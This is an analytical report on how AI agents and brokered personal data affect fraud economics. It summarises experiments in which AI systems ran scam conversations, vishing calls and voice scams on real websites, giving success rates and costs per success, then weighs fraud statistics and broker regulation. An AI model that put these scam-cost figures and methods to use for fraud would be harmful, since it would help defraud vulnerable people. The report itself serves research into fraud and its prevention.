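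These rates are a poor guide to how many people would pay, because Squire told every buyer that they were in a simulation and instructed them to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery. The same model also played both buyer and seller, so it is impossible to tell whether the seller was persuasive or the buyer was gullible.

The costs are more informative. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. With the four cheapest models, the cost per payment was less than half a cent. The models also stayed on task, since only five conversations ended without a clear outcome. Squire left out everything outside the conversation, including the marketplace account, the listing and the movement of the money.

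### Telephone calls

A phone call is harder to automate than a text chat, because the agent must understand speech and reply without a long pause. The two main experiments on fraudulent calls, both from 2024, tested different parts of the job.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI system could persuade people to reveal confidential information through vishing, or phishing by phone. The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company, and the system phoned each of them three times. In one of the calls, it tried to get a fictitious confidential phone number, password or Social Security number. It succeeded with 124 people (52%), at a cost of $0.50 to $1.16 per success.

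Warnings made a large difference. Of the participants asked only to act professionally, 77% gave the information away, compared with 33% of those who had heard that callers had already tricked the company's staff. Of the 116 who disclosed nothing useful, 61 refused, 48 put the caller off (for instance by suggesting an email), three gave false information, and software faults accounted for the other four. The researchers had already excluded 19 other participants because of technical problems, and counting those as failures would lower the success rate to 48%. People may well guard their own bank details more carefully than these participants, who were protecting someone else's invented secrets and whose job was to help callers.

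In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether an agent could carry out a fraud on real websites, for example by logging in to a victim's bank and transferring money. A researcher played a victim who believed everything, so the study did not test persuasion. The agent tried five scams five times each and succeeded in nine of the 25 attempts (36%). It stole an email login in three of five attempts, but completed the bank transfer and a fake tax demand payable by gift card only once each.

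Many attempts failed because the agent misheard a password or username, and others because it got lost on a complicated website. Successful runs cost between 12 cents and $2.51 in model fees, not counting failed attempts, and the bank transfer was the most expensive. If a failed transfer costs as much as a successful one, five attempts for each success would cost about $12.50, which is still very little compared with what most bank accounts hold.

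Current figures on reliability come from legitimate tasks. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice systems on 3,300 simulated calls to a bank's card-support line. The systems correctly completed 63% of the calls overall, 66% of the simple ones and 52% of those that needed several dependent steps. A call cost between 2 and 21 cents, before phone charges. Six of the systems ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model the researchers chose because most of the products supported it, so the strongest models would probably do better.

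A fraudster can use a system that fails on more than a third of calls, though a bank could hardly accept one, because a failed call costs a few cents and there are more numbers on the list.

### Moving the money

The best argument that agents change little is the shortage of money mules. Ten mules who each take one or two transfers can receive only ten to twenty payments, however many victims the agents persuade to pay.

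In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) built this limit into a simulation. Each campaign started with 50 mule accounts. In the baseline, 30% of its targets were AI agents that defenders had set up to pose as victims. The campaign lost an account whenever the fraudster gave its details to one of these decoys. All 16 simulated campaigns ended because the accounts ran out.

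Contacting people eight times as fast only made the accounts run out in two hours instead of sixteen. Cutting the cost of conversation to one-eighth raised the average profit per conversation from 29 to 40 units. But the fraudster then stayed longer with the decoys and lost accounts sooner, so the campaign ended after 543 conversations instead of 758. Average profit multiplied by the number of conversations gives a total of about 22,000 units in both cases.

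Much of this result follows from the assumptions. The fraudster can never replace an account, and only decoys use accounts up, so a fraudster who met no decoys could keep 50 accounts forever. The simulation shows how a fixed supply of accounts would cap earnings, but not whether the real supply is fixed. In one simulated case, total profit rose almost sevenfold when the fraudster reached eight times as many people and the number of decoys stayed the same.

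Cheap conversation doesn't remove the other limits on real operations. Banks block some payments, as Thomas Gan's bank did. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compounds hand each victim to a senior specialist for the payment stage, because a mistake there wastes weeks of work. If agents produced ten times as many trusting victims, the specialists' time would limit how many the compounds could defraud.

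The number of people who will pay is also limited. Romance-baiting continues until the victim runs out of money or breaks off contact, so the next fraudster to find that person gets less. Wider use of agents could also make people more suspicious of strangers who text them, much as warnings protected some of the role-playing secretaries.

The large syndicates, however, don't seem to lack ways to move money. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Romance-baiting victims often buy the cryptocurrency themselves and send it straight to the fraudster, so the first step doesn't need a mule, though launderers still have to turn it back into ordinary money. Georgetown Law's *Text-Based Scams & AI* (2025) lists payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges among the businesses that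 move victims' money to scammers.

Labour also costs these syndicates little compared with what they take in. Mishra gives an estimate of $43.8 billion a year in revenue for the Mekong region, where about three-quarters of the compounds are. Even if all 300,000 workers were there, that would be about $146,000 per worker. The revenue and workforce figures are both rough, but a coerced worker surely costs a small fraction of that. Replacing these workers with software would therefore add little to profits unless it also brought in more victims or larger payments.

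### Smaller payouts and more people

AI agents could plausibly defraud more people, because the workers now give up on many targets. Gressel and colleagues report that workers save time by dropping people who have little money, reply rarely or keep raising doubts. Herley's filtering argument predicts this behavior. To break even, the fraud needs a share of people to pay that equals Herley's threshold, which here is the cost of a conversation divided by the payout.

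Suppose a small fraud takes ten minutes of a person's time per conversation. The table uses the two wages from the earlier phishing model, Squire's cost for a text conversation, and a mid-range cost of ten cents for a call. It compares Squire's smaller fee with the $136 payout from the phishing estimates.

| Who holds the conversation | Cost | Share who must pay, $35 payout | Share who must pay, $136 payout |
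|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the American average wage | $5.76 | 16% | 4.2% |
| Person at $2.25 an hour | $0.38 | 1.1% | 0.28% |
| Voice agent | $0.10 | 0.29% | 0.07% |
| Text agent | $0.015 | 0.04% | 0.01% |

To cover the cost of the conversations, an American working alone would need about one person in six to pay the $35, while a text agent would need one in 2,300. That makes it worth pursuing people who are too unlikely to pay to justify ten minutes of a human's time. The agent is also 25 times cheaper than a worker paid $2.25 an hour. The table covers only the cost of the conversations, and the fraudster also has to pay to reach people and to cash out.

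Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for a model. That may no longer be true. A worker who sends 40 messages a day in each of 30 conversations writes 1,200 messages a day. At the prices of Squire's cheapest models, that many replies would cost less than $2. Models have to process more text in long conversations, which could multiply that figure several times, but the total would probably still be close to the cost of housing, feeding and guarding one person. Gressel and colleagues also stress that syndicates have a reason to switch because software can run from anywhere, while police can raid a building full of typists.

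AI agents also give fraudsters a cheaper way to get some of the information they would otherwise buy from data brokers. Workers in one compound had to find out each target's age, job, city, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few chats. A marketing list supplies some of that for 20 cents a name, which is less than the cost of ten minutes of even a badly paid worker's time. An agent can ask the same questions for a cent or two. The fraudster then needs little more than a working phone number, which is the cheapest part of a broker's file.

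Whether fraudsters will use agents mainly for small payouts depends on how long a mule account lasts. If a bank closes the account after two payments, two $35 fees are unlikely to cover the cost of recruiting the mule, so the fraudster would do better to save the account for larger sums. If the account stays open until enough people complain, small payments may be the better choice, since some victims won't bother to report losing $35 and banks rarely have reason to question such small sums. No experiment has measured this.

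Agents would therefore help syndicates and lone fraudsters differently. A syndicate with its own launderers and coerced workers could operate in more languages and would have fewer people to guard. A lone fraudster could use agents for work that previously required a syndicate's staff, but would still have few accounts and would want the largest possible payment into each one. The lone fraudster would therefore have a reason to pay a broker for a list that sorts people by net worth, even when talking to everyone costs almost nothing.

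## Do fraud statistics and criminal cases show the effect yet?

Fraud statistics and criminal cases do not clearly show the effect yet. Americans reported losing about a quarter more money to fraud in 2025 than in 2024, as we would expect if AI agents made fraud cheaper. But losses were rising before criminals had agents, and about half of the increase in the FBI's figures came from investment fraud, where criminals often find victims through adverts and social media. In Britain, losses to the frauds that depend most on personal details fell to their lowest level in years. No official statistics record whether a fraudster used an agent or bought data from a broker, so any effect has to be inferred from the pattern of losses.

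### What cheap targeting should do to the figures

If cheap targeting matters, fraudsters should contact more people, because a researched message now costs a few cents instead of about $19. A larger share of the people they contact should also lose money, since personal emails got 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones at the German university. The second prediction is less firm, because cheap messages also make it worth pursuing people who are unlikely to pay.

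Mid-sized losses should also become more common, because agents make it worthwhile to target people individually for sums from about $35 to a few thousand dollars.

The fastest growth should be in frauds where it helps to know something about the victim, such as posing as their bank, their employer or their grandchild. A fake investment advert needs no such knowledge, because interested people identify themselves by responding. AI agents could still increase investment fraud by making long conversations cheaper, but that growth would be little evidence about the effect of brokered data.

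### Attempts and victims

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and reported losses rose 26% to $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints are a poor measure of attempts, because most people who recognise a scam message delete it. The two American counts of phishing complaints also moved in opposite directions. The FBI's fell by 1% in 2025, while *New Report*, from the separate complaint site Fraud.org, gives a rise of 85%.

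In a foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, the fraud-detection firm BioCatch reports that scam attempts at nine UK institutions rose by 62% in 2025 and phishing attempts by 140%. Across the industry, cases in which a customer was tricked into sending money rose by only 7% that year. If the 62% and 7% figures were comparable, the share of attempts that succeeded would have fallen by about a third.

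The figures are only loosely comparable, because nine institutions are not the whole industry and better detection software finds more attempts. BioCatch also sells such software. Still, the gap fits the earlier argument that other factors limit fraud even when messages are cheap. BioCatch found that reported money-mule activity rose by 16%, far less than attempts did.

The best evidence that more targets are losing money comes from fraud reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The number of reports stayed flat in 2024, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More persuasive messages could have caused some of that increase.

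The jump could also have come from changes in who reports. The database takes reports from nearly 180 organisations, so a change in a few of them can move the average. If people who saw through scams stopped reporting them, the share of reports with losses would rise even if the scams were no more effective. The jump also came in 2024, when insiders knew of no scam compound that had automated whole conversations.

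### Large losses or middling ones

The FTC's evidence on loss sizes mostly goes against the prediction. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the agency's testimony to Congress, reports $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, up nearly 430% since 2020, and attributes the trend largely to more people losing $100,000 or more. Agents should matter least for losses that large, because a fraudster who expects $100,000 can already afford to pay a person for weeks of typing.

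Other figures show some movement towards mid-sized losses. Reported losses rose by 25% in 2024. The number of reports was flat, but the share involving a loss rose from 27% to 38%, so the number of people reporting a loss must have risen by about 41%. The average loss per victim therefore fell by about 11%. In the FBI's data, complaints about investment fraud rose by 52% in 2025 and losses by 32%, so the average loss per complaint fell by 14%, but at roughly $119,000 it is still too high to count as mid-sized.

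In Britain, fraud with stolen card details most clearly shows the pattern of more cases and smaller losses. UK Finance counted a record 3.2 million cases of remote purchase fraud in 2025, while the average loss per case had fallen to £132, from £300 about a decade earlier. Fraudsters increasingly get past one-time passcodes by tricking customers into revealing them, and an AI agent could do that work. But the average loss has been falling for years, and UK Finance says this is because the passcodes limit how much a thief can take.

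Fraud counts also rise when people make more payments. British card fraud fell by 5% relative to card spending in 2025. Open Banking (2026) reports more frequent but smaller frauds in the first quarter of 2026, averaging £676, for a newer payment method in which an app starts a transfer directly from the customer's bank account. Firms told Open Banking that fraud was growing broadly in line with the number of payments.

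By contrast, when British customers sent the money themselves, the average loss per case rose from about £2,090 in 2024 to £2,320 in 2025.

### Impersonation and investment

The FBI assigns each complaint to one crime type, which makes it possible to separate the number of complaints from the amount lost.

| Crime type | Complaints, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Losses, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Loss per complaint, 2024 and 2025 |
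|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | +52% | $8.65bn | +32% | $137,000, $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | +16% | $3.05bn | +10% | $129,000, $123,000 |
| Tech and customer support | 47,794 | +33% | $2.13bn | +46% | $41,000, $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence | 23,159 | +29% | $0.93bn | +38% | $38,000, $40,000 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | +87% | $0.80bn | +97% | $23,000, $25,000 |
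| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | −1% | $0.22bn | +208% | $360, $1,130 |
| Lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance | 5,623 | +52% | $0.19bn | +90% | $28,000, $35,000 |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | +48% | $0.19bn | +7% | $8,100, $5,900 |

Investment fraud accounted for about $2.1 billion of the $4.3 billion increase in total losses. Of the $8.65 billion lost to investment fraud, $7.2 billion involved cryptocurrency.

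Government impersonation best fits the prediction about personal details. Complaints nearly doubled while the loss per complaint barely changed, so losses grew mainly because fraudsters reached more victims. Tech support fraud, which also involves posing as someone the victim trusts, grew strongly too. But business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or executive to redirect a company's payments, grew more slowly than fraud as a whole. It should have benefited most from cheap research, because companies publish so much about their staff.

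The phishing row is probably the least reliable evidence in the table, though it looks like the best, with the same number of complaints and three times the money. Between 2023 and 2025, phishing complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064, while phishing complaints from everyone fell by a third. Fraudsters are unlikely to have changed their targets that much, so the FBI or its complainants probably changed how they recorded phishing or age.

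In the FTC's longer series, impersonation does not appear to be leading the growth in fraud losses. Losses to imposter scams reached $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to Quartz (2026), while total fraud losses grew more than fivefold. Between 2024 and 2025, losses to imposter scams rose by about 19% and losses to investment scams by about 39%.

The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) finds that these losses were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020. Social media had the largest reported losses of any contact method in 2025, although people most often reported being contacted by text message.

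The British figures are the strongest evidence against the prediction. UK Finance divides frauds in which customers send the money themselves into two groups. In the first, the victim means to pay a legitimate recipient, but a fraudster diverts the payment, for instance by posing as the bank, the police, a solicitor or the victim's chief executive. These frauds depend heavily on knowing whom the victim deals with. Losses to them fell about 13% in 2025, to £139 million, and three of the four types were at their lowest since 2020. In the second group, the victim willingly pays the fraudster for something false, such as an investment, a holiday let or a relationship. Losses to these frauds rose 35% to £437 million, and all four types reached record highs.

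Criminals in both countries can use the same models, so AI alone does not explain why government impersonation nearly doubled in America while impersonation shrank in Britain. UK Finance suggests that checks on the payee's name and warnings during payment work better against diverted payments. It had also credited education campaigns when impersonation cases fell by 16% in the first half of 2025 (UK Finance, 2025). AI may have made impersonation in Britain more effective, but better defences may have hidden the effect.

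Email may also matter less than the experiments suggest. In Britain, it started only 1% of the cases in which victims sent the money and accounted for 7% of the losses, compared with 12% in 2022. Banks couldn't trace the origin of another 24% of losses, so email's real share may be higher.

Fraud that uses personal data to pass identity checks fell in Britain in 2025. Losses from card accounts opened in other people's names fell 17% to £16.1 million, and losses from takeovers of existing card accounts fell 10%. American identity-theft complaints to the FBI rose 48%, but the money lost rose only 7%. Neither pattern suggests that agents have made stolen identity files much more profitable.

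### What the $893 million measures

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints in 2025. It counted 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. The FBI has no earlier count for comparison, so these figures can't show whether AI fraud is growing.

The label applies when "information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)," whether or not the fraudster used AI. It would cover a person who lost savings to a fake trading program that supposedly ran on AI, even if a human wrote every message. Companies also use AI as a sales pitch, and the FTC has sued some over exaggerated promises of what their AI could earn for customers. Investment fraud, where that pitch fits best, makes up $632 million, or 71%, of the FBI's total.

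| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of that type | Losses | Share of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
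| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3m | 4.8% |

The label also misses victims who never noticed the AI. Phishing has the lowest share of complaints in the table, although writing phishing emails is the use of AI that researchers have tested most. A well-written email doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. A cloned voice is easier to identify afterwards, because a grandmother who reaches her real grandson learns that the earlier call was fake. Victims attributed just over $5 million in losses to distress calls of this kind in 2025.

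In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were in the middle of cryptocurrency investment frauds, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. Similarly, the volunteers who mistook Gressel and colleagues' agent for a person would have had no reason to mention AI in a complaint.

The share of complaints that mention AI varies with age, from 2.7% among people aged 17 or under to 1.6% among those over 60. Older people may notice AI less often, or they may experience different kinds of fraud.

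Actual AI-related losses could be well above or below $893 million. The FBI infers that many victims don't realise AI was involved, because total investment losses were over $8 billion, far more than the AI-related part. But the gap would be just as large if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

The FBI's breakdown by crime type also omits about 8,900 of the 22,364 complaints, and the number of complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency is 7,623 in one chapter and 8,712 in another.

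### Fraud that nobody reports

The FTC's testimony cites a finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles consumer complaints. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, nearly 16 times the reported amount.

Under-reporting affects trends as well as totals. If 4.8% of victims complained one year and 6% the next, complaints would rise by 25% with no change in fraud. Reported losses rose by about that much in 2025. An advertising campaign or an easier online form could plausibly raise the reporting rate that much.

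Underreporting probably also hides the small losses that agents should increase most. Someone who loses $35 has little reason to spend an hour on a complaint, unlike someone who loses a pension. Official figures would therefore show a rise in $100,000 losses much sooner than a rise in $35 losses, so the lack of a reported increase in small frauds is weak evidence that they are not growing.

*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America scaled the FBI's total up about sevenfold to estimate the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. The AI figure is almost exactly seven times the FBI's $893 million. It assumes that people who notice AI report losses at the same rate as everybody else, and it has all the problems of the FBI's AI label. beSpacific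 describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the total, but the FBI's figures already include AI-related complaints.

The FBI passes its complaints to the FTC's database, so the two American totals overlap. They can't be added together, and a rise in both is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### The $20.9 billion estimate

The minority staff of the U.S. Congress's Joint Economic Committee estimate in *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026) that identity theft after four breaches cost consumers $20.9 billion, the largest figure linking data brokers to losses. The FBI's total for 2025 is the same by coincidence.

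The staff started with the number of U.S. residents exposed in each breach. They assumed that 31.7% of people exposed in 2017 suffered identity theft, and cut that share by a tenth for each later year. They multiplied the resulting number of victims by the proportion who lose money, which ranged from 58% to 69% by year in government surveys, and then by the median loss of $200.

The paper doesn't give a figure for each breach, but its method can be reconstructed. The table uses 69% for the two earlier breaches and 58% for the two later ones.

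| Breach | People exposed | Suffer identity theft | Of those, lose money | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | 147 million | 31.7% | 69% | $6.4bn |
| Exactis, 2018 | 230 million | 28.5% | 69% | $9.1bn |
| National Public Data, 2023 | 270 million | 16.8% | 58% | $5.3bn |
| TransUnion, 2025 | 4.4 million | 13.6% | 58% | $0.07bn |
| Total | 651 million | | | $20.8bn |

The most serious weakness is that the estimate has no comparison with people whose data was not exposed. The staff took the 31.7% from a 2016 survey, which they cite through a University of Texas paper. That figure is the share of people notified of a breach who experienced fraud that year. Some of them would have experienced fraud anyway, through a stolen wallet or a different leak, so attributing all of it to the breach makes the estimate too high. The staff also applied the same rate to every breach, whatever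 kind of data it exposed.

The victim counts for the four breaches add up to 651 million, nearly twice the population of the United States, so the average American is counted about twice. This also pushes the estimate up, unless each new breach adds as much risk as the first. Someone whose Social Security number leaked from Equifax in 2017 was probably not in twice as much danger after it leaked again in 2023. The method implies about 158 million cases of identity theft, 104 million of them with a loss.

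Using the median, by contrast, lowers the estimate of total losses. A total is the number of victims multiplied by the mean loss, and fraud losses are so uneven that the mean is usually much higher than the median. In 2025, about 200,000 people lost $3.5 billion to imposter scams. Their mean loss was around $17,500, 25 times the median of $700. The gap for identity theft may be much smaller, but the staff say that total losses are likely far greater than an estimate based on $200 a victim.

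Two other choices make the estimate too low. The survey covers fraud in one year, but a Social Security number stays useful to a thief for much longer. The staff also left out breaches without a published count of American victims, including one in 2019 that exposed records on 622 million people worldwide.

These errors don't cancel predictably. If half the identity theft would have happened anyway and half the exposures added no risk, the estimate drops to about $5 billion. If the mean loss is also four times the median, it returns to about $21 billion. The data doesn't support either adjustment more than several others, so the estimate is accurate to little better than an order of magnitude.

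The estimate also doesn't measure any effect of AI. Its fraud rate dates from 2016, and about three-quarters of the total comes from breaches in 2017 and 2018, before criminals had useful language models. It covers only identity theft, which agents have changed less than any other use of personal data, and it counts only stolen data, not data that brokers sold.

### Criminal cases

Criminal cases can show how a fraud worked, which complaint data rarely does. The FBI describes two large operations against call-centre fraud in late 2025. In November, police in San Diego made arrests and searches aimed at an international network that targeted older people. The network had over 500 suspected or confirmed victims, and losses were more than $40 million. In December, Indian police working with the FBI arrested six people in Noida who had posed as tech-support staff and as American agencies, including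 the Social Security Administration. More than 600 Americans lost $48.7 million to them.

Both frauds took about $80,000 per victim, enough to pay for a lot of human labour. The FBI doesn't mention AI in either case or explain how the callers chose the people they phoned.

There is better evidence that criminals use AI, but most of it comes from scam-compound workers and the software that C4ADS examined, not from court cases. The FBI describes investment fraudsters using AI to generate thousands of differently worded conversations, but it does so under the heading "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams" and names no case.

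There is also reasonably good evidence that criminals use brokers' data. The Joint Economic Committee Minority recounts a Fox News report that scammers used data from brokers and public voter rolls to send retirees fake polling updates and donation requests before the November 2025 elections. The Minority also describes how, after the Equifax breach, identity thieves forged a Social Security card and tricked a credit bureau into lifting the freeze a Minnesota woman had placed on her file. Neither account mentions AI, though an agent could plausibly have written the election messages.

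None of these cases involves both brokered data and an agent. That is weaker evidence against such fraud than it sounds, because neither police nor AI companies can easily see the link. Police need to prove that somebody took the money, and they have little reason to trace a list of names back to its seller. AI companies can read what happens on their own systems and ban the accounts involved, but they can't tell from a pasted list whether the fraudster bought, stole or scraped it. They also can't see what happens when the model runs on the fraudster's own computer.

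Prosecutions are also slow. Seven years passed between Epsilon's last sales to fraudsters and its managers' convictions, so a similar case involving an AI agent first used in 2025 might not reach a jury until the 2030s.

### Figures that would test the claim

Frauds that finish within a day should show the effect of agents first. UK Finance records an investment or romance fraud only when somebody confirms it, sometimes years after the first payment, so many of the cases it logged in 2025 began before agents worked well. A fake call from a bank reaches the statistics much sooner. If cheap targeting matters, quick impersonation frauds should grow faster than investment fraud in the figures for 2026 and 2027, especially in countries whose banks don't check the payee's name. If impersonation keeps shrinking relative to investment fraud even in those countries, fraudsters are probably using AI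 mainly for conversation, and brokers' files matter less.

Agencies could also use the losses they already record to publish how many people lost between $50 and $5,000 each year, by type of fraud. These counts would test the prediction about middling losses far better than averages, which a few investors with very large losses dominate. Fraud surveys of random samples of people would capture small losses that go unreported.

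To test the role of brokers, researchers need to know what the fraudster already knew about the victim at first contact. Complaint forms could include a question about this. Victims can't tell whether a machine wrote the message, but they usually remember whether the fraudster knew a grandchild's name, an old address or which bank they use. If the share of victims who remember such details rose along with the number of complaints, that would be good evidence of targeting. Researchers could then check how many of those details were for sale, and compare victims with similar people who had lost nothing.

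## Would restricting data brokers reduce fraud?

Restricting data brokers would probably reduce fraud a little overall, and some kinds of fraud much more than others. Scams that depend on finding a certain kind of person would fall most, because an agent can't easily look up who has dementia or who answers prize letters. Email fraud against people with public web pages would hardly change. American lawmakers have mostly relied on letting people ask brokers to delete their data, which helps those who ask but leaves brokers with plenty of other names to sell.

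### How rules for brokers affect a fraudster's profit

Rules for brokers can reduce a fraudster's profit by raising the price of data, or by making likely victims harder to identify, which lowers the conversion rate.

| Rule | Effect on the formula | How a fraudster could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion on request | Takes individuals off lists but leaves the price and quality of the other names alone | Contact somebody else |
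| Ban on selling certain data | Lowers the conversion rate, because lists no longer single out people who are old, ill or in debt | Ask people directly, or use traits that are still on sale |
| Duty to check buyers | Adds a fixed cost, such as setting up a front company | Buy through a reseller |
| Security duties | Make newly stolen identity files scarcer and dearer | Use files stolen earlier |
| Liability for knowing sale | Lowers the conversion rate, because brokers stop choosing victims for known fraudsters | Find a broker that doesn't ask |

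A higher price for names mainly deters small frauds. At the German university's click rate and the middle conversion rate, a personalized AI email brings in 32 cents and costs four cents to produce and send, so it makes money if the name costs less than 28 cents. Names in the Duke purchases cost between 12 and 32 cents, and adding ten cents to each would wipe out the profit on most of those lists. But a fraudster who takes $10,000 from one person in every 10,000 contacted earns a dollar per name, so an extra ten cents would matter little.

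The effect of a ban depends on how much better the banned lists are than ordinary ones. Suppose a list of people with a certain trait costs 20 cents a name and doubles the conversion rate, so that each email makes a profit of 40 cents. If a ban leaves the fraudster with an ordinary list at four cents a name, the profit falls to 24 cents, so the fraud is still profitable. If the trait instead makes people five times as likely to pay, the ban cuts the profit from $1.36 to 24 cents. Neither the court cases nor the experiments show which example is more realistic. Macromark admitted that lists of earlier victims worked best, which suggests that at least some lists are much better than average.

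Letting people have their data deleted on request makes them safer but does little to reduce total fraud. A fraudster who orders 5,000 names still gets 5,000, and contacts other people in place of those who left the database. Total fraud falls only if so many people leave that the remaining names become scarce, or if the people who leave are the most likely victims.

### How California's Delete Act works

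California passed its Delete Act in 2023. The state's privacy agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, enforces it.

California requires a business that acted as a data broker in one year to register by 31 January of the next and pay a fee, currently $6,000. A broker that starts trading in February therefore doesn't have to register until the following January. Brokers must declare whether they collect certain kinds of information, such as immigration status, union membership or precise location, and whether they shared data in the past year with governments, police, developers of generative AI or a "foreign actor", which the law defines as China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, a broker that gets any of this wrong owes $200 for each day the error stays in the registry, even if it was an honest mistake.

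The second part of the law is a single website for deletion requests, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, which opened on 1 January 2026. According to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)*, a resident proves that they live in California, enters as much identifying information as they choose, and sends one request to more than 600 registered brokers. People can also send a request for someone else, such as an elderly relative.

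Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to log in at least once every 45 days, collect the new requests and delete the matching records. People may wait up to 90 days to see the result. All registered brokers should have finished their first round by November. Repeating the deletions matters because brokers keep buying data, and a record deleted in August could otherwise be back by late December.

Brokers that receive a deletion request must delete names and addresses, financial, health and location data, and anything they have inferred about the person (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Without Remedy*). But federal laws on credit reports, banking and health override some of these duties. The files most useful for passing identity checks may therefore be among the hardest to delete.

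By mid-July 2026, more than 300,000 Californians had signed up to have data brokers erase their personal data, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). That is about 0.8% of the state's 39 million residents. If they appear on brokers' lists as often as other residents do, a list of 5,000 Californians would lose about 38 names. Still, 300,000 is many more requests than brokers typically reported for 2024. Among those that published figures, the median received about 7,000 deletion requests, some of them from outside California.

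Brokers also sell to businesses that aren't brokers, which add the data to their own customer records. Californians who ask such a business to delete their data have not been able to make it delete what it bought. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a law, signed in September, that will let them do so from January 2027. The law doesn't extend DROP to these businesses, so people will have to ask each one separately.

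### Fines and enforcement

CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists Delete Act orders against nine companies between late November 2025 and late August 2026, including large ones such as S&P Global and Clarivate. A broker that fails to register or doesn't delete data on time risks a fine of $200 a day.

In the latest fine, the Virginia firm SalesIntel agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and promised to honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. The fine equals 182 days at $200 a day. SalesIntel could earn back that amount by selling 182,000 names at 20 cents each, and it advertises more than 200 million professional contacts.

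The registration rules don't restrict the sale of SalesIntel's data, though people in the file can now ask for deletion. CalPrivacy's *SalesIntel Research Inc Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2026) quotes the firm's claim that every contact comes with a verified email address, a direct mobile number, a job title and "full org chart context". A fraudster posing as a company's finance director could use all of this. A coworker's name was one of the details that made phishing emails more convincing in the survey by Francia and colleagues.

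In August, CalPrivacy also brought its first case against a broker under both the Delete Act and the state's general privacy law. The broker was LocateSmarter, the Iowa company that paid $116,490, partly over its opt-out demands. It had also failed to register, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*. None of the LocateSmarter, SalesIntel and Datamasters cases concerned what buyers did with the data.

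Independent audits should eventually make it easier to see whether brokers delete people's data. The Delete Act requires one every three years from 2028, and in November 2026 CalPrivacy proposed that brokers hire outside auditors to assess their compliance (Appel, 2026, *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*).

### Checking buyers

The Californian duties described so far protect the people in the files, but none requires brokers to find out who is buying, which is a large gap. A witness quoted by the Joint Economic Committee Minority told a House committee that brokers "appear to do very little customer vetting", and the Duke purchases broadly support this.

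The law could require brokers to check buyers much as banks check customers. Brokers would have to identify each customer, record why the customer wants the data and refuse sales that look suspicious. The effect would depend on what brokers check. The two brokers that refused the Duke team did so partly because it had no website, and a coding agent can now build a respectable one in minutes. Brokers could instead require a verified company owner or an established bank account, which are much harder to fake.

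Such a check would hit small fraudsters hardest, because setting up a front company is a fixed cost. If a front company cost $2,000, it would add 40 cents a name to an order of 5,000 and two cents a name to an order of 100,000. Forty cents is above the 28-cent limit in the earlier calculation, even before the fraudster has paid for any names. Buyer checks would restore some of the advantage of size that cheap software had reduced, and large operations would still be able to buy names.

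Checks help only if brokers act on the results. If the law had required brokers to refuse suspicious customers, KBM's managers would have broken it just by overriding their finance department, and a regulator wouldn't have had to show that they took part in the fraud.

Under the fraud laws used against Epsilon, KBM and Macromark, prosecutors have to show, roughly, that a broker knew it was selling data to fraudsters. They won because employees had written down what they knew. If brokers are liable only for knowing sales, they have a reason not to ask questions, since a broker that doesn't ask has less to hide. A duty to check buyers fixes this by making it an offence to sell without checking.

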